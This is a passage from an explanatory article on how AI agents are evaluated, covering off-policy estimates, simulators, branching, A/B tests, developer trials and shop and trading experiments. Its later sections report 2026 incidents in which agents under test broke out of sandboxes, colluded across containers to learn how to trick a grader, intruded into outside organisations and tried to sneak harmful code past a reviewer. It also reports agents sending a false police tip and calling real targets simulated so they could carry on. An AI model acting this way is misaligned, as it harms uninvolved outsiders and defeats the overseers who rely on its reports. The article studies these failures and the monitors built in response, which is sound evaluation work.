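Multiplying the probability ratios across steps makes the estimate unreliable for long runs. If the new agent is 0.8 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 50 steps, the weight is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001, so the record has almost no effect on the estimate. Weights average 1 over many runs, so a few other records must have very large weights, and the estimate depends on whether the sample includes them.

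The more the agents differ, the faster this becomes hopeless. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each step's ratio is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. Then 1,000 records give about as much information as 140 real runs of the new agent. If the ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it takes about 70,000 records to match one real run.

Differences between language-model agents can be much larger. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared released agents with the models that had produced their records. The weights of individual runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One standard method, which combines weights with a learned estimate of future scores, returned values as large as 6 × 10²⁰ for a task scored from 0 to 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within bounds, but one record can then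 determine nearly all of it.

More records don't help with actions that the old agent never took. If the customer-service agent had never transferred a case, the ratio for a transfer would have a zero in the denominator, and the records would contain no evidence of how transfers turn out. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) calls such gaps "audit blind spots". They are hard to avoid when an action can be any text. At temperature 0, the old agent nearly always takes the same action in a given situation, so the records cover almost no others. The probabilities may also be unavailable, because many companies don't reveal them and differently worded replies can lead to the same action.

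Li and colleagues propose to fill the gaps with a small number of new trials. Let dᵢ be the share of its time that the new agent spends on one combination of situation and action, and qᵢ the share of the available data that covers it. They choose trials to reduce

Ψ = Σ dᵢ² / qᵢ

which is 1 when the data match the new agent's behaviour exactly. Suppose the new agent divides its time equally between two actions, but 99% of the records show only one of them. Ψ is then about 25. If new trials of the rare action make up a fifth of the combined data, it falls to about 1.5. The bound that the researchers derive for the estimate's squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs, so a few well-chosen trials can be worth more than many additional records of the old agent.

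The tests used a grid world, a simulated moon landing and driving records, all with short lists of possible actions. Nobody can list every possible action of an agent that writes its own commands, so it is unclear how well the method would work for such an agent.

### Learned simulators

Another approach is to train a model of the environment on old records and let the new agent act inside it. Unlike a fixed record, this simulator can respond to actions that nobody took before, but the accuracy of its responses depends on what it learned from the records.

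Liu and colleagues built a simulator of this kind. It uses diffusion, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in stages, to produce a numerical summary of a whole observation at once. Most text models write an observation one token at a time, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. An adapter converts the summary into a form that the agent's language model can read, the agent chooses an action, and the simulator produces the next summary. Other parts of the simulator predict the score and determine when the run ends. The estimate for an agent is the average over at least 32 simulated runs.

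The team trained the simulator on 256 to 744 recorded runs for each of four benchmarks: Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). None of the runs came from the agents under test. To get agents of different quality, they replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then compared the simulator's ranking of the five versions with the ranking from real trials.

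| Test | Real score, no random actions | Real score, all random | Predicted, no random actions | Predicted, all random | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.065 | 0.508 | 0.364 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.589 | 0.478 | 0.82 |
| ALFWorld, earlier agent | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.67 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.80 |
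| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.484 | 0.458 | 0.90 |

A sixth test, which involved ranking ten versions of two HotpotQA agents, had a correlation of 0.81, bringing the average to 0.82. The best of the five older methods averaged 0.48, and ordinary importance sampling averaged −0.61.

The correlations are weaker evidence for the simulator than they seem, because an agent that acts at random more often will usually do worse, and predicting that doesn't require a simulator. Ranking the five versions by their share of random actions gives an average correlation of 0.93 with the real scores in the table, compared with 0.82 for the simulator. The researchers noticed and corrected the same problem in one of the older methods, which scored about 0.9 on every test only because its formula gave lower values as randomness rose. The correlations are also very uncertain, because each test has only five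 versions. The 95% interval for the earlier ALFWorld agent runs from −0.91 to 1.00, and single simulations of the later one gave correlations between −0.50 and 1.00.

The predicted scores are much too high. In ALFWorld, agents that acted entirely at random solved none of their 72 real tasks, but the simulator gave them scores of 0.54 and 0.78. One possible cause is that training used each successful record five times because successes were rare. Liu and colleagues say they tested rankings, not the accuracy of the scores, so a company shouldn't use these numbers to decide whether an agent is good enough to release.

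The simulator also didn't save much time here. Five simulations of each test took between 75 and 225 minutes, while the real trials took between 50 and 200 minutes. Simulation would be worthwhile where real actions are expensive or hard to undo.

A large language model can also simulate the environment without special training, but it may omit or invent parts of it. *OccuBench* (2026) uses this method to test agents on professional tasks. In one task, which required assigning a database specialist, GPT-5.2 as the simulator left the only suitable person off the staff list, so the agent chose the one candidate it was shown and failed. In another, GPT-5.2 invented a free hospital room, and the agent lost credit for using it. *OccuBench* found that agent rankings were reliable when the simulator was capable enough, and it recommends checking that every task is still solvable after any change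 of simulator.

Robotics researchers have compared simulators with reality more often. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a video-based simulator whose results had a correlation of 0.86 with the real performance of a robot's control software under unfamiliar conditions, although it underestimated the success rate. The survey also describes SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. The simulated trials made the estimate more precise only when they predicted the matching real trials well. Evaluators of software agents could also check how well a simulator predicts matching real trials before trusting it.

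### What branching costs

Branching avoids these problems because the new agent acts in a real copy of the environment. Restoring that copy is usually the less demanding part. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that restoring a coding environment took 14.2 seconds by copying its files, restarting the agent and re-executing earlier actions. Restoring a snapshot of a whole virtual machine took about half a second, and the paper's own system, which saves only what has changed, took 1.86 milliseconds. Speed matters most for programs that branch at nearly every step. With the slower methods, these programs spent 39 to 51% of their time saving and restoring. *RippleCP* (2026), which saves the files and the conversation but not running programs, took 9.7 seconds per restoration and used about 14 megabytes per snapshot.

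Most of the work is in running the agent to completion many times. *The Replay Gap* used one original run and four branches for each task. If each branch is as long as the rest of the recorded run after the branch point, the total is three times the work of a single run. One continuation per branch also gives little information about success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% at a single branch point, an evaluator needs about 90 continuations with the change and 90 without it.

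In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to identify which summaries make an agent fail, a question that justified the resources required. A harness that condenses long conversations may write several summaries in one run, and a single bad one can cause failure. Comparing complete runs with and without summaries can't identify the bad one, both because there may be several per run and because runs differ by chance.

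The researchers restored the environment at 197 points where a summary had replaced the conversation. From each point, they ran the agent nine times with the full conversation and nine times with the summary, for a total of 3,546 continuations. The harness made no further summaries during these runs. Only 11 of the original summaries lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Of the 67 summaries in runs that had originally failed, 43 made no difference to success, so a developer who blamed every summary in a failed run would usually have been wrong. In runs that had originally succeeded, 27 summaries did harm. The small effects are uncertain because the standard error of a difference between two groups of nine can reach 24 percentage points.

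To reduce the number of runs, Min and colleagues start with one pair of continuations per point. They run a second pair for the half of the points that looks most harmful, and a third for the worse half of those. For 197 points, this would take about 345 pairs instead of 1,773. Some points look bad only by chance, so selecting the worst results exaggerates the harm. This makes the method better for finding points that may be harmful than for measuring how harmful they are.

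### When branching is worth the cost

Branching makes sense when a change takes effect at a known step and the later steps depend on it. Examples include handing a run to another model, summarising the conversation, replacing one action, or adding a check before a payment. Branching is unnecessary for a single question, where a stored answer will do. To compare two models on complete tasks, both should run from the beginning, because a branch would start the new model in a situation that the old one created and that the new one might never have reached by itself.

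Even with a suitable question, the evaluator has to choose the branch point carefully. Suppose an agent deleted the wrong file at step 8 and failed at step 20. An evaluator could restore step 15, remove the mistake from the conversation and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this measures only the effect of what the agent reads. The file would still be missing, but the conversation would not show the deletion, a combination that no real run would produce. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the evaluator has to branch before step 8.

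Screening the recorded runs first can greatly reduce the number of continuations needed. For their benchmark of repairs, Canale and Soulis repeated each candidate run's original action five times. They kept a failed run only if the agent then recovered in at most one of the five repeats, and a successful run only if it succeeded in at least four. This removed 40 of 143 candidates, whose outcomes depended too much on chance to show clearly the effect of changing a single action.

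A change that helps at one branch point also needs testing in complete runs, because it can alter which situations the agent reaches later. Min and colleagues used the harmful summaries to rewrite the instructions for summarising, then ran the agent from the start on 168 new AppWorld tasks. The agent solved 68.5% of the tasks in all three runs with the original instructions and 79.8% with the new ones, about the same as the 78.6% it solved without summaries.

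## Trials on live work

Evaluators can return a database or a code repository to an earlier state, but not a company's customers or the stock market, so they need live trials to answer some questions. These trials differ mainly in how much the agent is allowed to do and what the evaluator can compare the agent with.

### Shadow mode, canary releases, A/B tests and single cases

Suppose a company wants to replace its customer-service agent with a new version. The safest trial is *shadow mode*, in which the new version reads each message as it arrives and proposes a reply or a refund, but the old version still handles the case. The company learns how the new version reacts to real requests and what it costs to run, and staff can read the cases where the two versions disagree. But shadow mode can't support a causal claim about results, because it doesn't show how customers would have responded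 to the new version. As with log-stitching, once the two versions differ, the customer's next message is a response to the old version's reply.

In a *canary release*, the company gives the new version a small share of real cases, perhaps 1%, and keeps a way to undo its actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and cloud services, gives the example of a service that slows down after an update. The agent may propose diverting traffic, but the change must pass automatic checks before it goes live in a canary release, with triggers that reverse it if something goes wrong. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that make changes themselves.

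A canary release shows real consequences, but it protects people only if the company notices a failure quickly and can reverse it, which is possible for a changed network setting but not for a sent email. Comparing the canary's results with last month's mixes the effect of the new version with the effects of everything else that has changed since then. To support a causal claim, the company must assign cases to the new version at random and compare them with cases the old version handled during the same period, as in a small A/B test.

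An *A/B test* assigns customers at random to the old or the new version and runs both at the same time. A holiday or a price rise then affects both groups, so the difference in their results estimates the causal effect of the new version, though only for these customers during this period. The groups can influence each other, for example if customers who got a generous refund tell others how to ask for one. Evaluators can also mislead themselves by checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% threshold, two identical versions would appear to differ about 14% of the time.

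When only one real setting is available, such as a single shop, an evaluator can run a *single-case field trial*, in which one agent does a job there with no comparison group. The evaluator can follow everything that happens, including situations nobody thought to put in a test. They may learn from the log why a particular sale lost money, but they can't tell from one case how often such a sale would happen or whether another model would have avoided it.

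### How many sessions a trial needs

Suppose the old version resolves 60% of customer sessions and the company wants to detect a rise to 62%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of sessions needed for each version is

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.62, this is 7.84 × 0.4756 / 0.0004, or about 9,300 sessions per version. A company with 500 sessions a day across both versions would need 37 days. Detecting a rise to 70% would take about 350 sessions per version, while a rise to 61% would take about 37,500.

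The evaluator can't use a paired comparison to reduce the number of sessions, because each live request normally goes to only one version. The formula also applies only when sessions are independent. If the company assigns customers rather than individual sessions to a version, and each customer has m sessions whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten sessions per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each version needs about 17,700 sessions.

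Serious failures need a different calculation, because the company hopes to see none. If each session has a probability p of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 sessions is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. A quick approximation is 3/n. After a clean canary release of 1,000 sessions, a company that goes on to handle 50,000 sessions a month could still face 150 serious failures a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean sessions.

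Even these limits hold only if the company notices every failure and later sessions resemble the early ones. If it noticed only half the failures, the limit after 1,000 sessions would be 0.6%. Canary releases often start with employees or easy requests, and a clean record there is weak evidence of how the agent will handle angry customers or unusual refunds.

### Cursor's test without semantic search

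An A/B test can measure the effect of one component of an agent system if the two versions differ in nothing else. Cursor ran such a test on *semantic search*, a tool that finds code by its meaning, so the agent can ask where a program handles logins without knowing the file's name. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain, published by Cursor in November 2025) describes the test. Two groups of users had the same model, but one group's agent had semantic search, while the other's had only text-matching tools such as grep.

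Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when the agent had semantic search, and 2.6% more on codebases with at least 1,000 files. Without semantic search, users sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that expressed dissatisfaction. Both groups used the same model at the same time, so semantic search is the most likely cause of these differences.

Heule and colleagues explain that the average effect is small because the test covered all requests, many of which need no search. This makes the effect harder to detect. If a tool raises success by 5 points on one request in ten and does nothing for the rest, the average rise is 0.5 points, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many sessions as detecting 5 points. The result for large codebases is therefore more informative than the average, provided that Cursor decided to examine them before seeing the data. Heule and colleagues don't say whether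 it did. They also give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't specify whether the percentages are relative changes or points. If retention were a yes-or-no result with a normal rate of 60%, detecting a change of 0.3 points would take about 418,000 sessions per version.

Cursor wants to know whether the agent did good work, and both measures are *proxies* for this, which are easier to record and usually go along with it. Users may keep bad code because they never read it, and a user who gives up in frustration sends no follow-up request. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company tracks several proxies and looks for them to move together, instead of optimising one. This guards against the quirks of a single measure, but not against problems that all the measures miss, such as a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year.

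Cursor's result also went out of date within a year. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) that its own agent had gained a similar tool, which shortened tasks by 2% without changing their quality. By July, Cursor had dropped semantic search from the agent features in its documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). In Alphayellowcat's forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff said that newer models had become so good at text search that the semantic tool no longer helped meaningfully. The agent now tries several likely search terms at once.

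Another user in the thread objected that text search still does worse when nobody knows what name to look for. The staff referred to internal tests but gave no figures, so outsiders can't check how large that loss is. Cursor had another reason to drop the tool, since it no longer has to store a searchable index of its customers' code. Even if the 2025 test was sound, it may be a poor guide to what the tool would add to a 2026 model.

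### METR's trials with software developers

METR's first trial of AI coding tools, with data from February to June 2025, involved 16 developers and 246 tasks, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers worked on mature open-source projects with which they had five years of experience on average, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial compared people with and without AI tools, so it didn't measure how well an agent works alone. Users can also adapt to AI in ways that make a randomised trial hard to run.

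Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The researchers warned against sweeping conclusions, according to Fortune, because the sample was small and specialised and the tools were those of one moment. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
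|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include no change. METR considers a speed-up likely but treats the data as only very weak evidence of its size, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

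Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers keep out of the trial. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the 60% saving, the average in the trial falls to about 27%. The comparison is still fair for the submitted tasks, but it understates the saving across all of the developer's work.

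Dropping tasks after assignment is worse, because it can make the two groups unequal. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks in that group, the remaining ones are easier, and working without AI looks faster than it is. Time also became harder to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked.

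METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, which raises the estimated overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%. The author deliberately chose values that favour a large speed-up, so the 20% figure shows how sensitive the estimate is to these adjustments and isn't a best guess.

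Repeating the original design is therefore unlikely to settle the question, and the alternatives have drawbacks. METR could pay more for a shorter, more intensive trial. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing tasks but make the work less like their own. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. METR (2026) used a survey in its May report and called surveys a flawed but useful complement, since they are cheap but people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

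### Thirty days of trading

Financial markets offer a clear measure of success, under conditions that the people running a trial can't control. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) used them to study whether an agent's results show how well it works. They ran five models on their benchmark, LiveMACEBench, from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Every four hours, each agent looked at current prices for six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks and decided whether to trade. Trades were simulated using real prices. Each account started with $10,000 of simulated money and carried its gains and losses through the whole month.

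As in shadow mode, the agent's orders never reach the market, but its account carries over, so its earlier decisions affect what it can do later. The models traded over the same weeks, so they all faced the same market. Each model ran in a basic version and in four others, which added a larger set of tools, a memory, trading rules or a team of specialised agents.

For the version with more tools, the researchers also calculated a tool score from 0 to 1. A model judge's ratings of whether the agent chose relevant tools, used them efficiently, gathered enough information and reported it faithfully make up 55% of the score. The other 45% depends on how well the agent found suitable tools, how often its calls worked and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

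| Model | Return, basic version | Return, more tools | Tool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | −2.07% | 7.79% | 0.760 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | 7.09% | 0.789 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45% | 5.73% | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83% | 2.55% | 0.864 |

Grok had the highest return and the lowest tool score, and about a third of its tool calls failed or achieved nothing. Agents with similar returns could also behave differently, which their balances alone would not show. In the version with trading rules, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 both gained about 5.7%, but DeepSeek obeyed all the strict rules in 88% of its decision rounds and GPT-5.4 in 68%. When GPT-5.4 broke a rule, it had often put too much money into a single asset.

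Luck probably explains part of the mismatch. On the first day, GPT-5.4 with more tools bought 13 shares of the chip maker Nvidia, which rose by 15.2% in the next two weeks. If the agent kept the shares, they had gained about $370 by then, which could account for its entire $222 lead over the basic version. The four models' order by return is close to the reverse of their order by tool score, but chance alone would produce an order at least that close to a full reversal one time in six.

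Zhao and colleagues also point out that pairs of models swapped places 21 times during the month when ranked by return and never when ranked by tool score. Much of this difference may come from how the two measures are calculated, rather than from the tool score measuring something more lasting. The tool score is an average over all the rounds so far, about 170 by the end, so each new round tends to change it less. Cumulative return adds up gains and losses and can keep wandering. A stable score can also be irrelevant, so the researchers would need to show that the tool score predicts results in other months.

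The researchers excluded two runs from the comparisons. In one, the account display lagged behind the trades, so Gemini-3.1-Pro treated its order as failed and repeated it several times. They discarded this run because the platform was at fault. The other was Grok's run with a team of agents. Its replies, including one with 1,363 nearly identical tool calls, caused long delays and left the record incomplete. This exclusion is harder to justify in a test of how Grok would perform in practice, because an agent that gets stuck in this way has failed at the job.

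### A real shop and a simulated one

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, has had agents run a vending machine both in a simulation and in a real office. In the simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from prices, the choice of products, the day, the season and the weather.

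Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. One human player finished with $844. In one short run, Claude mistook a pending delivery for a completed one, concluded that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI when its account was still being charged the daily fee.

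Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, reports that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that year. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment, and employees could message the agent to request products. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler, so even this live trial was partly staged.

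The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into discounts and free items, and that it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

The original simulation could not have revealed the weakness for discounts, because its customers could only choose whether to buy, not haggle. The live shop, however, was a single trial. At the end of March, Claudius made up a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and then claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this and couldn't estimate from one trial how often it would happen again.

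A second *Project Vend* report from Anthropic followed in December 2025. The shop had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, but so much had changed at once that nobody can separate the effect of the better model from the effect of less demanding customers. Anthropic had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and added customer-tracking software and better tools for checking costs. It had also opened shops in New York and London, and added one agent to handle custom merchandise and another to act as chief executive. Meanwhile, the employees who bought from the shop had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

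The chief executive shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It also approved about eight times as many of Claudius's requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of the chief executive, and gives more credit to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. This is plausible, since the rule addresses a mistake that Claudius had repeatedly made, but no shop ran without the rule at the same time for comparison.

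Andon Labs has since made the simulation more like the real shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Simulations also let researchers observe misconduct without real victims. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which three models ran rival machines and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it.

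The real vending machines are still a narrow test. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), seven were running by August 2025, in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Employees there are unusually interested in tricking an AI shopkeeper and may also be better at it than most people. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that Andon Labs had moved on to shops and cafés within a year of the first machine. Customers there are more ordinary, but the conditions are even harder to control.

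### What random assignment can repair

Live trials of different models can be hard to compare because business conditions change between them. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, which shares its title with the paper, Petersson (2026) described a café in Stockholm that Gemini 3.1 Pro managed for a few months at a loss. Among other things, the model agreed to a 99% discount. Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, and results seemed to improve. But Gemini had managed the café during its launch, when newspaper coverage brought in unusual customers, and GPT-5.5 took over a quieter business. The profit chart also left out fixed costs, so it doesn't show that the café broke even under either model.

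A live trial can reduce this problem with a different schedule. Andon Labs could have randomly chosen each morning which model would manage the café that day. Over enough days, publicity and bad weather would have affected both models about equally. This method works less well when one day affects the next. A customer who got 99% off on Monday may expect it again on Tuesday, and GPT-5.5 would have to sell whatever Gemini had ordered. Assigning whole weeks would reduce these effects, but a three-month trial has only about 13 weeks.

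Randomly assigning users to two versions of an agent over the same period controls for changing conditions, as long as the versions don't interfere with each other. It only partly controls for users adapting. If users in both groups get bored with tricking the agent, the effect largely cancels out. But if people need two months to learn to use a new agent well, a two-week test will miss the benefit, even with random assignment. And if the measured outcome is a poor proxy for what the company wants to improve, random assignment gives a reliable estimate only of the effect on the proxy.

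A live trial also can't repeat an event. When Andon Labs let Gemini run a radio station, a listener asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. To find out how often models would do this, the team used a form of branching. It copied the station with its real history up to the request, then continued in simulation, running 25 trials for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. By the calculation used for canary releases, 25 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

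The real history also makes the agent less likely to suspect a test. Petersson reported that in an ordinary simulation, the model Claude Fable considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. Agents in the copied environments showed much less awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The copies are therefore better for studying how an agent responds to one request than for predicting how it would run the station for another month, with simulated listeners in place of the real ones.

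## Harm to outsiders when tests have live access

When Andon Labs tested copies of its radio station, no real listener heard what the agents played. Tests on real websites and services don't protect outsiders in this way. Evaluators want real sites because copies leave out much of what an agent will encounter at work. But they don't yet know what the agent will do, which is partly why they run the test, so it may do things nobody planned. Employees who bought from Anthropic's office shop at least chose to deal with an AI shopkeeper, whereas outsiders such as the clerk who reads a form or the company whose server the agent reaches never agreed to take part.

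### Security tests that reached real organisations

The most serious cases of 2026 came from security tests, in which an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. Evaluators usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for attacks, to measure what the model can do without them. Agents reached the internet in three sets of tests, by a different route in each.

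In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own container, had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic grader worked so that they could trick it. Agents that look for shortcuts usually damage only the score, but these agents harmed a company that had no part in the test. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

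OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic could contact only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed.

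Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator who tried 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no incident, so a short trial without incidents is poor evidence that live access is safe. The rate is also an average, and tests differ widely, as the third case shows.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

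Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the models on those figures would be risky because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Live access let one trial change the environment of the next, which is a flaw in the measurement as well as a danger to outsiders.

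AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour: a faulty prompt made the task look impossible in some runs, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no monitor was watching the test as it ran. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Unplanned actions during ordinary tasks

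Few companies run security tests, but many let agents search the web and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe cases, some on the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of its tool for reading web pages. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the detailed examples came from tasks unrelated to attacks, such as web research, scientific analysis and data collection.

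Fortune reported in October that, in one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal, which is fair if impact means lasting damage. The police objected that two months passed before anyone detected and reported the false tip, a delay that matters because outsiders can't correct the effects of a test they don't know about.

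### Whether the agents knew that the targets were real

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation that its security incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It had based that explanation on Claude's description of the real systems as part of a simulation. If it were right, sealing the network properly would solve most of the problem. The withdrawal came after Anthropic's researchers branched from the recorded runs, changed the evidence shown to the three models, and found that they reacted differently from one another.

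- *Claude Mythos 5* mostly carried on when the evidence of a real target became clearer, even though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
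- *An internal research model* had stopped by itself in the original run once it realised that the target was real. In most of the new continuations it kept going, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The last result undermines a hopeful reading of the July report, which noted that only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic had cautioned that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison of the models.

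Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

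### How the evaluators responded

Anthropic halted its security evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic suspended live web access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

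OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. AISI still allows internet access in its evaluations, but staff must justify each grant. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. The US government also reacted. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) mentions a White House directive that AI companies secure their systems.

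Suspending live access protects outsiders during tests, but it doesn't protect them from the released product. Customers still send Claude to real websites, and if nobody has tested it there, their work becomes the first live trial. Clearer instructions involve a similar trade-off. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, but it adds that people give agents vague tasks every day. Tests with only precise instructions are safer, but they leave out the situations in which these failures are most likely.

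### Consent and liability

A website's owner can agree to a test, but not on behalf of everyone who uses the site. If GitHub allowed test accounts, for instance, the volunteers who review code there still wouldn't know that a contributor was an agent under evaluation. In the AISI case, GitHub hadn't agreed either, and it confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. Evaluators can get fuller consent by recruiting organisations whose staff know about the test, or by controlling the accounts at both ends of every exchange. People who know about a test may behave differently, which makes the results less realistic.

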